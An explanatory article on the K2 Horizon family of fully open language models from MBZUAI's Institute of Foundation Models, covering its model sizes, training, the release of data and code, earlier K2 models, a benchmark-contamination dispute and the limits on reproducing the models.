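# K2 Horizon: six fully open AI models from Abu Dhabi's Institute of Foundation Models

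## What is K2 Horizon?

K2 Horizon is a family of six large language models from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), a research laboratory at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. IFM released all six on 3 September 2026, in sizes from about 0.9 billion to about 375 billion parameters. In its launch announcement, MBZUAI (2026) called this the largest fully open model release in the history of AI, meaning that IFM was releasing the data, code and methods behind the models as well as the models themselves.

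The models and their code are released under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. Because some companies advertise a model as open but attach their own licence with extra conditions, Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, checked the models' description pages on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and found Apache 2.0 on all six. IFM's technical report, *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), followed on 16 November. It lists the training datasets under Apache 2.0 as well, except for one collection of web text under CC BY 4.0, which requires attribution.

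All six models take in and produce only text. In September, the model cards listed English as the only language, except for the 0.9B model's card, which also listed Chinese.

### Terms

A language model is mostly a very large set of numbers. These are its parameters, or weights, and training sets their values. The model handles text in tokens, each of which is usually a word or a piece of one. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The five larger K2 Horizon models have a vocabulary of 250,624 different tokens and the 0.9B model has 64,256. (In names and figures, B stands for billion and T for trillion.)

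The context window is the most text, measured in tokens, that a model can process at once. Five of the six models have a context window of 524,288 tokens, or "512K". Artificial Analysis puts this at about 786 A4 pages in *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*.

Training has three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This stage uses most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge. Mid-training continues the same task on more carefully chosen text and longer passages. IFM pre-trained every model on passages of 8,192 tokens. It then mid-trained the five larger models on about 1.9T more tokens, lengthening the passages to 32,768 tokens, then 131,072, then 524,288. IFM stopped at 131,072 for the 0.9B model because it is meant for small devices with limited memory.

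Post-training teaches the model specific skills. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Another is fine-tuning on examples of good answers. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point during training, and a series of checkpoints lets other researchers see when a model gained an ability.

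IFM built the models mainly to work as agents. An agent is a model that works through many steps using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a search engine, whereas a plain chatbot answers once and stops. For example, an agent might look for a bug in a program, edit a file, run the tests, read the error message and try again.

Four of the six models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. The other two are mixtures of experts (MoE), in which most of the parameters sit in sub-networks called experts. In each MoE layer, a router picks a few experts for each token, and the rest stay idle. The flagship 375B model has 61 layers. In 58 of them, the router picks 8 of 192 experts, and one additional expert processes every token. The flagship uses about 23B parameters, or about 6% of its total, to process any one token. These are called its active parameters, and the "A23B"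 in its full name, 375B-A23B, refers to them.

This design reduces computation but not storage. The 36B-A4B model uses about a seventh as many parameters per token as the dense 32B model, but its weights take up slightly more space (75 GB versus 70 GB). It also applies expert routing inside attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. IFM calls this mixture-of-value attention (MoVA).

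### The six models

The parameter counts, training tokens and context windows in this table come from the K2 Team. The last column combines the K2 Team's and MBZUAI's descriptions of the intended hardware.

| Model | Total parameters, without / with embeddings | Active parameters, without embeddings | Architecture | Pre-training tokens | Context window | Intended device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
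| 0.9B | 0.88B / 1.08B | 0.88B | Dense | 5.0T | 128K | Watches, glasses, phones |
| 3.7B | 3.78B / 5.06B | 3.78B | Dense | 21.9T | 512K | Phones, consumer computers |
| 7B | 6.95B / 9.00B | 6.95B | Dense | 21.9T | 512K | Phones, consumer computers |
| 32B | 32.2B / 34.8B | 32.2B | Dense | 21.9T | 512K | Laptops, on-premise servers |
| 36B-A4B | 36.2B / 37.4B | 4.67B | MoE with MoVA | 21.9T | 512K | Local hosting, on-premise servers |
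| 375B-A23B | 376.1B / 379.2B | 23.6B | MoE | 15.1T | 512K | Servers with several GPUs |

The flagship was pre-trained on fewer tokens than four of the smaller models. Those four, from 3.7B to 36B-A4B, share the same training text and recipe, so researchers can compare them more directly with each other than with the flagship or the smallest model.

MBZUAI described the 0.9B model as compact enough for a watch and the 7B model as small enough for a phone. In November, the K2 Team described the 0.9B model as suited to phones and the 7B model as suited to "consumer hardware." The 7B model's weights take up 18 GB in their original form, more memory than most phones have, so the model would have to be compressed to run on them.

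### Why sources give different sizes for the same model

Anyone who looks up the flagship will find it at 375B, 376.1B and 379.2B parameters, with 23B, 23.6B or 26.7B of them active. None of these is a mistake. They differ over whether to count the embeddings, two large tables at either end of the network. The first turns each token of the vocabulary into a list of numbers that the network can work on (6,144 numbers in the flagship). The second turns the network's final list back into a score for every token. Each table therefore has as many entries as the vocabulary size times the length of the list, and the flagship's two together hold

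2 × 250,624 × 6,144 ≈ 3.08 billion parameters.

The K2 Team's count of 376.1B covers only what it calls the backbone, without the two tables. Adding the tables' 3.08B parameters gives 379.2B. Adding them to the active count of 23.59B gives 26.67B, the figure in the setup guide *IFM/K2-Horizon-375B* from vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The true workload lies between the two active counts, because the model looks up only one row of the first table for each token but uses the whole second table to choose the next token. For the 36B-A4B model, vLLM's *IFM/K2-Horizon-36B* likewise gives 5.95B active parameters, compared with the K2 Team's 4.67B and the 4B suggested by the name. The K2 Team notes that the names are nominal size classes.

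Whether to count the embedding tables hardly matters for the flagship, where they are under 1% of the total, but it matters a good deal for the small models. Embeddings make up about a quarter of the 3.7B model, which has 5.06B parameters in all, and nearly as large a share of the 7B model, which has 9.0B. (IFM's model card *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF* uses the more precise term "7B-core".) The 0.9B model has a smaller vocabulary, presumably in part because the full one would put about 0.77B parameters in its two tables, almost as many as in the rest of the network. MBZUAI described the 3.7B model's reasoning as the best in the industry "under 4B", but the model is under 4B only without its embeddings.

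Sources also disagree about the flagship's context window. The technology site tbreak incorrectly gave it as 131,072 tokens, while the K2 Team and vLLM's guide both give 524,288. The smaller number appears in vLLM's guide as a setting in the suggested launch command, which limits how much text the server will accept.

### What MBZUAI claimed at the launch

Apart from the size of the release, MBZUAI's main claim was "top-tier performance in every size class". It claimed a new state of the art for the three small models, calling the 0.9B model the best of its size in mathematics, reasoning and tool use, and the 7B model the best of any under 10B parameters. It said only that IFM had built the flagship to compete with leading open-weight models. The day after the launch, Cornelißen pointed out that every benchmark score so far came from IFM itself.

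IFM's own results contradict the claim for one size class. IFM released the 32B model unfinished in September. In the model card, *K2-Horizon-32B-FP8*, IFM labelled it "Stage1", noted that the final checkpoint was still to come, and compared it with three other dense models of about the same size. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, beat it on eight of nine measures. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests multi-step work in a computer terminal, Qwen3.8-27B scored 79.8% and the 32B scored 36.6%. IFM's finished 36B-A4B model scored 58.6% on the same test, so the weak result is specific to the unfinished 32B and does not apply to all of IFM's models near that size. By November the K2 Team was listing final weights for all six models.

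MBZUAI also named three technical innovations. The first, "diffusion distillation", lets a model produce blocks of tokens in parallel instead of one at a time. MBZUAI said this made models roughly three times faster with no loss of quality. In November, the K2 Team, which calls the resulting add-on Uno, reported a speed-up of "up to 2.2×", which is the better figure to use because it is later and more detailed. The second innovation, MoVA, improves reasoning without extra computation, according to MBZUAI. The K2 Team reported more specifically that the 36B-A4B model nearly matches the dense 32B model after training on the same data. The third is a routing technique that sends each task to the cheapest model able to handle it. The K2 Team does not list it among its main contributions, so it is probably best seen as a feature for developers who run several of the models together.

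A more practical promise was that developers could prototype on a small model and move to a larger one without changing their workflow. This is plausible for the tools and prompt format. It holds less well for the architecture, because the family includes dense models, a mixture of experts and a mixture of experts with MoVA, and the 0.9B model tokenizes text differently from the others.

The models were immediately available from Hugging Face, for use with vLLM or the similar program SGLang. Customers could also pay for access through Compass, Cerebras, AWS and Nebius instead of running the models themselves.

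### Open-weight and fully open

Most models called open are open-weight. The developer publishes the final weights but keeps all or most of the training data private. Anyone can run such a model, and usually adapt it, but outsiders cannot check whether benchmark questions were in the training data, trace an odd behavior to its source, or retrain the model with one thing changed. The developer of a fully open model also publishes its training data and training code. People disagree about how much of the data a developer must publish for a model to count as fully open.

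*Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, places K2 Horizon at the most open end of this scale. Some Chinese developers are in the middle because they release weights but little information on how they made them. OpenAI and Anthropic are at the other end and, according to Reuters, publish neither. Eric Xing, IFM's founder and MBZUAI's president, told Reuters that the aim was to set a reference point for "what a truly open model release can look like". The K2 Team's own standard requires the full development history, including checkpoints from every stage of training, the pre-training data, the logs and all the code.

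IFM had not yet met that standard on launch day. MBZUAI announced that every model shipped with its training data, but IFM wrote on the flagship's model card, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, that the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints "will be released". Cornelißen tried the links to the pre-training and mid-training data on 4 September and could not open them. Much of the September coverage still reported that the whole package was already public.

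### Names that cause confusion

K2 Horizon belongs to IFM's line of K2 models, which also includes K2, K2-Think and K2 Think V2. It is unrelated to Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that often appear first in a search for "K2".

An article from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, *EleutherAI 發布業界最大開源 AI 模型艦隊 助推全球研發* (2026), also misidentified the maker, crediting the whole release to EleutherAI, a separate research group with its own open models. The article is otherwise a fairly close rewrite of MBZUAI's announcement, and the founder, laboratory director and May 2025 founding date it gives for EleutherAI are IFM's.

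## Who built it, and what came before it?

MBZUAI launched IFM on 22 May 2025 at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California (MBZUAI, 2025). It added a new laboratory in nearby Sunnyvale to the two it had already announced, in Paris and Abu Dhabi. K2 Horizon's line of models goes back further, to December 2023, when researchers from MBZUAI, Carnegie Mellon University, several other universities and the American company Petuum presented LLM360, a project to publish language models together with everything used to make them.

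The K2 Team lists two contacts for K2 Horizon, and both also wrote papers on LLM360. Eric Xing, IFM's founder, is an author of the early ones. Zhengzhong (Hector) Liu is the first-named author of the papers on LLM360 and on K2-65B, the first model in the K2 line.

In a press release, MBZUAI (2026) credits the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) with PAN, a world model (one that predicts how an environment will change), and says that IFM's engineers contributed to language models for Arabic (Jais), Hindi (Nanda) and Kazakh (Sherkala). IFM's home page, *The Future of AI Starts Here*, lists Jais among the institute's own models, although Jais came out in 2023, two years before the institute existed.

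| Model | Released | Parameters | Pre-training tokens | Published besides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | December 2023 | 6.7B | 1.3T | Data, code, logs, 360 checkpoints |
| CrystalCoder | December 2023 | 6.7B | 1.4T | Data, code, logs, 143 checkpoints |
| K2-65B | 2024 | 65B | 1.4T | Data in training order, code, logs, 140 checkpoints |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | 32B | None by IFM (built on Qwen2.5-32B) | Post-training data and code |
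| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70B | About 12T | Data, code, logs, checkpoints |
| K2 Think V2 | January 2026 | 70B | Those of K2-V2 | Reinforcement-learning data and code, added to K2-V2's |

### LLM360 and its first models

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) complained in *LLM360* that developers were disclosing less and less about open-weight models even as the models improved. They checked 14 earlier releases for seven things, including the training code, the data and the intermediate checkpoints. GPT-J, which EleutherAI released in 2021, had all seven, while Mistral and Yi, from late 2023, had none.

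A description of a model's training data is much less useful than the data itself. Meta disclosed the mixture of sources behind its first LLaMA model but not the code that processed them. Other groups rebuilt the dataset from the description and trained models on it, but those models scored lower than LLaMA. Something in the processing or the training must have differed, and outsiders could not tell what.

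The LLM360 researchers divided Amber's training text into 360 chunks and published a checkpoint for each, so anyone can look up which text the model was trained on between one checkpoint and the next. They used 224 GPUs, and at the speed they reported, the whole run would take about 25 days without interruptions. When they tested all 360 checkpoints, they saw two patterns that the final weights alone would not have shown. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, first fell and then rose, while the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, seemed to decline as training went on.

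Amber was not especially good, even for its time. Its best fine-tuned version averaged 53.2 on four benchmarks, while the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 at about the same size averaged 56.3. The other model, CrystalCoder, was trained on English and code.

### K2-65B: the same method at ten times the size

Amber had only 7B parameters, so training it may have taught researchers little about the difficulties of training a large model. In *LLM360 K2*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) described a 65B model and noted that nearly all earlier fully reproducible models had at most about 12B parameters. They reported that their model beat Meta's LLaMA-65B and roughly matched Llama 2 70B with about 35% less computation. The reduction follows from the size of the model and its training data, since computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, and 65B × 1.4T is 35% less than Llama 2's 70B × 2.0T.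 The more interesting claim is that the model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B despite being smaller and training on less text.

The project's most unusual publication was a record of two training failures, in which the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, jumped sharply. Large runs are prone to such spikes, but developers seldom publish what happened. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint each time, as most developers would, but first let the damaged run continue for a few steps. It published the checkpoints from those steps for others to study.

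Size also made open release harder. The team saved 360 checkpoints from the main stage of training but had uploaded only 120 when it wrote the paper, because each took up more than 100 GB. Another 20 came from the second stage.

MBZUAI later overstated K2-65B's novelty by calling it the world's first fully reproducible open-source foundation model. Amber and EleutherAI's Pythia models came earlier. Liu, Tan and colleagues claimed only that, to the best of their knowledge, K2-65B was the first fully open model of its size.

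### Why the first K2 Think used another developer's model

IFM built K2 Think on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model pre-trained by Alibaba. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team taught this model to reason at length before answering. They wanted a strong base that was small enough for quick experiments. They also wanted one that Alibaba had not already tuned for reasoning, so that any improvement would come from their own methods. They described the work as practice for extending IFM's in-house models.

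They first fine-tuned Qwen on worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning, using nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers from a dataset called Guru. Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning applied directly to Qwen improved its score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, by nearly 40%, but applied after the fine-tuning it added only about 5%. The fine-tuned model still scored well above the one trained with reinforcement learning alone. To save computation, they also tried limiting answers to 16,000 tokens at first and then allowing 32,000, but this left the model worse than it had been before reinforcement learning.

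MBZUAI (2025) did not name Qwen when it announced K2 Think, though the technical paper does so in its abstract. MBZUAI called the system "fully open source", from its training data to its deployment code. In The National's *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system to rival OpenAI* (2025), Xing called it "home-grown technology", and the newspaper reported MBZUAI's statement that others could replicate it end to end. Others could replicate IFM's part, but nobody outside Alibaba could repeat Qwen's pre-training, because Alibaba had not published the data.

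### The dispute over K2 Think's scores

MBZUAI said that K2 Think outperformed reasoning models 20 times its size and led all open models in mathematics. It based the mathematics claim on K2 Think's average score of 67.99% over 263 competition questions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 67.20%, Nvidia's Nemotron 32B 65.78% and DeepSeek V3.1, with 671B parameters, 64.43%.

Researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab published a critique the same month. Their most serious charge was contamination, meaning that test questions had been in the training data. They matched at least 87 of the 173 questions in Omni-MATH-HARD, the largest of the four mathematics tests, to problems K2 Think had trained on, and found similar overlap for about 22% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench. They also called the comparison unfair because K2 Think had three attempts at each question and help from an outside model,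 while its rivals had one attempt without help, and because IFM had run GPT-OSS at medium instead of high reasoning effort.

The outside help was substantial. Before K2 Think saw a question, another language model wrote a plan for solving it. K2 Think then produced three answers, and a language model compared them in pairs to pick the best. Cheng and colleagues explained all this in the paper and also published the scores without it: 86.26% on AIME 2024, 77.72% on AIME 2025, 66.46% on HMMT 2025 (a student tournament run by Harvard and MIT) and 56.74% on Omni-MATH-HARD. The first three tests have 30 questions each, so the average without help is

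(30 × 86.26 + 30 × 77.72 + 30 × 66.46 + 173 × 56.74) / 263 ≈ 63.6%.

That is lower than the scores of GPT-OSS 120B, Nemotron 32B and DeepSeek V3.1. By IFM's own numbers, a larger system containing the 32B model narrowly led the open models in mathematics, but the 32B model alone did not.

The lead also depended on how IFM averaged the scores. Omni-MATH-HARD, the test on which the SRI Lab found the overlap, supplies about two thirds of the questions. If all four tests count equally, K2 Think scores 76.6% even with its outside help, behind GPT-OSS 120B at 78.5% and DeepSeek V3.1 at 77.8%. The paper makes a plainer mistake in discussing LiveCodeBench, where it claims a large win over GPT-OSS 20B. It gives that model's score as 42.20%, but its own results table lists 73.22%, well above K2 Think's 63.97%.

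K2 Think, with 32B parameters, still scored 63.6%, slightly above the 62.99% that IFM measured for Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B, although the contamination charge applies to K2 Think's score here too.

At the launch, before the critique appeared, Xing told The National that "even criticisms and stress tests" would help improve the model. MBZUAI's blog post *K2 Think V2* (2026) is the closest thing to a reply in IFM's later publications. It does not mention the SRI Lab, but it lists "decontamination against key evaluation benchmarks" among the improvements to the Guru dataset and reports an outside evaluation by Artificial Analysis. These changes answer the criticism for the new model, but the post does not defend the old scores, and IFM did not withdraw them. In July 2026 the original model card, Hugging Face's *K2 Think*, still listed the same figures under the label "pass@1", which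 normally means one attempt per question.

### K2-V2 and K2 Think V2: a base model of IFM's own

By 2025, K2-65B was a weak foundation for reasoning. In the technical report *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team argued that a model had to be strong as well as open, because researchers learn little from trying to teach a weak model to reason. K2-V2 had 70B parameters, only slightly more than K2-65B, but IFM trained it on nearly nine times as much text.

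Most of that text came from TxT360, a collection that the LLM360 team had built from 99 snapshots of the public web and a set of curated sources such as academic papers and court opinions. The team removed duplicates across the whole collection, then repeated the better documents. It judged quality partly by how many years a page had stayed online. At this stage it preferred text written by people to synthetic data, but it did include roughly 950 billion words of questions and answers that a small Mistral model had generated from TxT360 documents.

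The K2 Team's main change was to teach reasoning during mid-training, where developers often leave it to post-training. IFM added examples of planning and backtracking, as well as worked solutions, including those to more than 250 million mathematics problems. MBZUAI's *K2* (2026) reports that the model scored 55.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, before fine-tuning and 69.3% after a short round of it. The original K2 Think, with its planner and three attempts, had scored 71.1%.

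The run also showed that small trials can give the wrong answer about a large model's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Trials on a model of 257 million parameters had suggested lowering the rate gradually to zero. In the full run, progress stalled once the rate fell below 1% of its peak, so the team held it there for the rest of pre-training.

K2 Think V2 followed on 27 January 2026. IFM started from the fine-tuned version of K2-V2 and added two rounds of reinforcement learning, the first of about 200 steps with answers of up to 32,000 tokens and the second of 50 steps with up to 64,000. MBZUAI's press release called it the first K2 Think to be "open from end-to-end", implicitly acknowledging that the earlier version, built on Qwen, was not. IFM could now publish the pre-training data because it had done the pre-training itself.

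MBZUAI also called the model "100% sovereign" and said it used only data curated by IFM. IFM controlled and documented the whole process, but it drew on outside data and models, as the developers of nearly every language model do. Some of the science questions came from Nvidia's Nemotron dataset, and the Mistral model that wrote K2-V2's synthetic questions and answers has open weights but unpublished training data.

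Artificial Analysis measured a gain of 4 points over K2-V2 on its combined index. Most of the gain came from a rise in the long-context reasoning score from 33% to 53% and a fall in the hallucination rate from 89% to 52%. The hallucination rate is the share of questions answered wrongly, rather than declined, among those the model fails to answer correctly. The model was still weak at agentic tasks, and MBZUAI acknowledged that it had not yet tuned the model to use tools for them.

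### What K2 Horizon kept and what it changed

The K2 Team presents K2 Horizon as the successor to K2-V2. The team kept K2-V2's training framework, loss-spike detector, fine-tuning data and web corpus, the last in a revised version called TxT360-v2.

The most visible change is that K2 Horizon has six models instead of one. Amber, K2-65B and K2-V2 each let researchers follow a single model through its training, but comparing the three reveals little about the effect of size because the data and methods changed each time. Pythia offered a proper comparison across sizes in 2023, but only up to 12B parameters and on 0.3T tokens. Four of the K2 Horizon models share a corpus, which extends such a comparison to 36B parameters and far more text. The family also includes mixture-of-experts models, whereas K2-V2 was dense.

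IFM also abandoned its earlier caution about synthetic text. About 10T tokens of K2 Horizon's pre-training data are synthetic, which is close to the size of K2-V2's entire corpus.

The K2 Team taught K2 Horizon agent skills earlier in training, as it had done with reasoning in K2-V2. K2-V2 had learned to use tools mainly in its final fine-tuning. For K2 Horizon, IFM included agent trajectories from the start of mid-training, when it first lengthened the context window. It then applied reinforcement learning to the K2 Horizon models themselves, whereas it had previously released a base model and left the reasoning to a separate K2 Think.

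## What has been published, and what has not?

IFM released weights for all six models, including one that was unfinished, on 3 September 2026. By 16 November it had added intermediate checkpoints, training logs, its training code and 21.6 terabytes (TB) of data, nearly all of it for pre-training. Two large parts of the training data are still missing. IFM does not republish text that it took from other publishers' datasets, and for mid-training and post-training it offers the programs that made the data instead of the data itself.

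### From September to November

MBZUAI announced that every model shipped with its training data, but IFM promised less at the launch. According to Cornelißen, IFM promised checkpoints, code, configurations and detailed logs, along with either the training data or recipes for making it.

IFM's model cards also contradicted each other. On the 7B model's card, IFM said it had released the intermediate checkpoints and that the training data and code were public. On the cards for the flagship and two other models, *K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B* (2026) and *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*, IFM said it would release all of these.

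The two dataset links that Cornelißen could not open returned HTTP 401, which means the visitor has no permission to see the page. Neither dataset was among the 17 that IFM had made public. He saw this as IFM announcing data before releasing it, not as fraud, and advised anyone who wanted the models for their reproducibility to check the data first.

The K2 Team published the most recent full inventory on 16 November. It lists 380 checkpoints, 23 quantized builds (compressed versions of the models), 21.6 TB of training data, logs from 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. The pre-training data is now public under different names from those in the September links. IFM's dataset card *TxT360 v2* has a preview of the web text and lists four companion datasets. Neither list includes a mid-training dataset.

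### The five datasets

| Dataset | Contents | Subsets | Size | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxT360-v2 | Higher-quality web pages; questions and answers based on web text | 3 | 5.29 TB | CC BY 4.0 |
| Math-Reasoning | Worked solutions to about 250 million problems; tutoring dialogues; rewrites as study guides and conversations | 5 | 4.46 TB | Apache 2.0 |
| Code-Reasoning | 259 million synthetic programming tasks, with solutions to many of them | 7 | 3.28 TB | Apache 2.0 |
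| SFT-Reasoning | Answers to instructions with checkable requirements; chat and tool-use conversations rewritten as plain text | 2 | 159 GB | Apache 2.0 |
| Pretrain-Behaviors | Texts that demonstrate reasoning, planning, data science, games and other skills | 7 | 8.37 TB | Apache 2.0 |

Models wrote most of the text in the last four datasets, which make up about three quarters of the release by size. IFM could publish this text freely because its own pipelines had generated it. IFM had less freedom to publish human-written code and non-English text, most of which came from other publishers.

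The 21.6 TB does not exactly match what the models read in pre-training. Code-Reasoning, for example, includes 23.7 million long solutions that IFM set aside for mid-training, as well as an earlier version of its reasoning data.

The Apache licence also covers the models and the code. TxT360-v2 has a CC BY licence, but IFM can license only the rights it holds, so people who wrote the web pages in the dataset might still object to how their text is used. On the dataset card, IFM warns that the text may include stereotypes, sensitive topics and unsafe content, and leaves any filtering to the user.

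### Checkpoints, logs and code

The K2 Team gives the number of checkpoints and logged runs for each model. The last column below is an estimate that assumes every checkpoint is as large as the final weights.

| Model | Checkpoints | Logged runs | Final weights | All checkpoints, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 36 | 11 | 2.2 GB | 0.08 TB |
| 3.7B | 68 | 11 | 10 GB | 0.7 TB |
| 7B | 70 | 14 | 18 GB | 1.3 TB |
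| 32B | 69 | 7 | 70 GB | 4.8 TB |
| 36B-A4B | 69 | 7 | 75 GB | 5.2 TB |
| 375B-A23B | 68 | 8 | 758 GB | 52 TB |

A university group could keep the full history of the 7B model on a single large disk. The flagship's history would take up more than twice the space of all the published training data.

The logs record the training loss and the results of regular benchmark tests. IFM has not explained some of these results. For example, early in mid-training, the 3.7B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 percentage points, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by about 15. Both scores had recovered by the next test, and the loss looked normal at the time. Outsiders can now look for the cause, provided that IFM kept a checkpoint from close enough to the drop.

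Three of the code repositories matter most for anyone who wants to repeat the work:

- **xLLM** is the framework IFM used for pre-training, mid-training and fine-tuning. For K2-V2, IFM had used it only from mid-training onward.
- **RL360** is the system for reinforcement learning. IFM built it largely from existing open programs, and the repository records which version of each one it used and includes a sample training recipe.
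- **Eval360** runs the benchmarks. The K2 Team used it to test its own partly trained models and their competitors under the same conditions.

Most of the other repositories hold the pipelines that made the training data.

### What is missing

| Material | Amount | What outsiders have instead |
|---|---|---|
| Other publishers' web, code, mathematics and instruction datasets | About 9.4T tokens | Names and the parts used; most are available from their publishers |
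| Multilingual text | About 1.9T tokens | Names of the main sources |
| Mid-training and post-training data | 1.17T tokens in 106 million documents and trajectories | Pipelines for making similar data |
| Coding environments for reinforcement learning | About 38,000 | The pipeline that built them |
| Conversations from IFM's internal coding-agent sessions | 52,640 | Nothing listed |

The first two amounts are what IFM had available for pre-training, and the models were not necessarily trained on all of it. Most of the 9.4T tokens come from Nvidia's Nemotron collections, and another 1.8T come from RefineCode, a collection of source code.

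The five published datasets could contain anywhere from roughly 40% to 80% of the pre-training text, judging by the mixture that the K2 Team describes. IFM's synthetic mathematics, code and behavior texts made up about 40% of the mixture, and IFM has published almost all of them. Ordinary source code made up about 13% and multilingual text about 7%. IFM republished neither, so at least a fifth of the pre-training text is missing from the datasets. Much of the remainder is web text, some collected by IFM and some from Nemotron. The range is wide because the K2 Team counts these two sources together.

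A researcher can download most of these datasets and follow the K2 Team's notes on which parts it used. For example, the team removed answers written by Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B from one instruction dataset and those written by Meta's Llama models from another. The researcher's copies will match the team's only as long as the publishers leave the originals unchanged. The Arabic text looks hardest to rebuild because it includes a corpus assembled for the Jais models, part of which the K2 Team describes only as "books and news".

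The K2 Team writes that outsiders can use its pipelines to regenerate the data for the later stages of training. IFM provided more for K2-V2, publishing the mid-training data itself as a dataset, *TxT360-MidAS*.

Regenerated data will resemble the original but not match it exactly. One pipeline starts from pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects on GitHub. A language model turns each change into a programming task, and a second model, Qwen3.5-397B, attempts it in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment). IFM collected 2.3 million trajectories this way. Because models choose their words partly at random, a second run would produce different tasks and attempts. Other pipelines relied on about 5 million requests to a web search service, whose results change over time. An outsider would also have to pay for the computing power to run the teacher models, some of which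 are larger than the K2 Horizon flagship.

### What outsiders can do with the release

The release is best suited to comparing models. The 7B and 32B models were trained on identical batches (the passages processed before each weight update) in the same order, so comparing them shows fairly cleanly what a larger dense model gains from the same text. For four of the models, a batch is about 20 million tokens.

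The 3.7B and 36B-A4B models were also trained on the same batches. They use similar numbers of parameters for each token (3.8B and 4.7B), but the 36B-A4B model has nearly ten times as many in total. Comparing them could show what the extra parameters contribute, given that most are idle for any one token. But the 36B-A4B model also has a different attention design, so researchers could not attribute the whole difference between the models to the extra parameters.

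The K2 Team draws more attention to how closely the 36B-A4B model matches the 32B. Both models were trained on the same corpus, but in different orders. Over 22T tokens, the order probably makes little difference to overall scores, but it would matter to anyone studying when each model learned a particular fact.

Tracing a behavior back to the training data is harder, but the K2 Team did so in one case. In all 2.3 million trajectories from the pull-request pipeline, the software project was in a folder called "/workspace", and the model learned to look there even when the project was somewhere else. On tasks that did not name the folder, it needed twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%. IFM varied the folder from the fourth stage of mid-training onward. The five published datasets do not include these trajectories, so an outsider with only those datasets could not have found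 the cause, though the pipeline's code might have offered a clue.

The prospects are better for behavior learned from web text. Web pages in *TxT360 v2* come with their address, the date they were copied and the copy's location in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. IFM also released the code for Search360, a search engine it built over 994 million documents, which finds passages by meaning as well as by wording. A researcher could build a similar index and look for passages that resemble something a model wrote. A resemblance would only suggest that the passages caused the behavior. To show that they did, the researcher would have to train a model without them, which is realistic only at a small scale.

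The checkpoints also give less precise timing than Amber's 360, which were about 3.6 billion tokens apart. The 7B model has 70 checkpoints across all its training stages, so its pre-training checkpoints are more than 300 billion tokens apart on average. The K2 Team's inventory includes no record of which text the models were trained on at each step.

Pre-training has the most complete data, but rerunning it would take by far the most computing power. Less would be needed for the later stages, whose data is missing. For the 7B model, the two stages with the longest passages together used about 0.3T tokens, compared with 21.9T in pre-training.

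Varying IFM's work is more practical than repeating it. IFM labels the checkpoints from the end of pre-training and of each mid-training stage, and the K2 Team gives the batch sizes, learning rates and step counts. A researcher could take the 7B checkpoint from the end of pre-training, continue training it on different data with xLLM, and compare the result with IFM's.

### Why an exact copy is out of reach

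Even a group with all of IFM's data and hardware should not expect to get the same weights, because IFM could not exactly repeat short stretches of its own training. Near step 199,500 of the flagship's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The K2 Team restarted from a checkpoint ten times. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those failed there or within a few steps, while the other did not.

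The likely reason is rounding. A computer rounds its results as it adds long lists of numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the differences can grow over thousands of training steps. The order can matter even when running a finished model. SGLang's *K2 Horizon* guide includes a setting for the 36B-A4B model that reproduces the order in which xLLM added up the router's numbers during training.

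Human decisions also shaped the run. During the flagship's pre-training, IFM went back to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one 40 times, and engineers sometimes chose how far back to go. Anyone repeating the run would probably hit problems at different points and have to make different decisions.

Reinforcement learning is even less repeatable. When training the models on agent tasks, IFM ran many attempts at once and updated the weights with whichever finished first. A slow server could therefore change which attempts went into a batch, which would change the updated model and the attempts it made next.

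A model of similar ability is a more reasonable goal. The four models trained on a shared corpus followed nearly the same loss curve once the K2 Team adjusted for their different final losses, even though they differed in size and read the text in two orders. This suggests that small accidents in pre-training have little effect on the overall result. No comparable evidence exists for post-training, where the missing data and the random timing matter more.

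### Reuse so far

So far, people outside the institute have mostly used the release to run the finished models. vLLM and SGLang provide setup instructions for all six. Cornelißen counted between 151 and 220 downloads per model on the day after launch, too few to show much about their popularity.

IFM has replaced some of the weights since September, including those of the unfinished 32B model, so users who need repeatable results should specify an exact revision of each model, as SGLang's instructions do. For the 7B model, SGLang's instructions and IFM's September card point to different revisions, so two people reporting results for "K2 Horizon 7B" may have tested different files.

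No outside group appears to have published work based on the training data or the training code. The page for *TxT360 v2* showed three downloads in a month. This may only be because the data is new. It became public some time after 4 September, and training even a small model on it would take a while.

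## Is it the largest fully open model?

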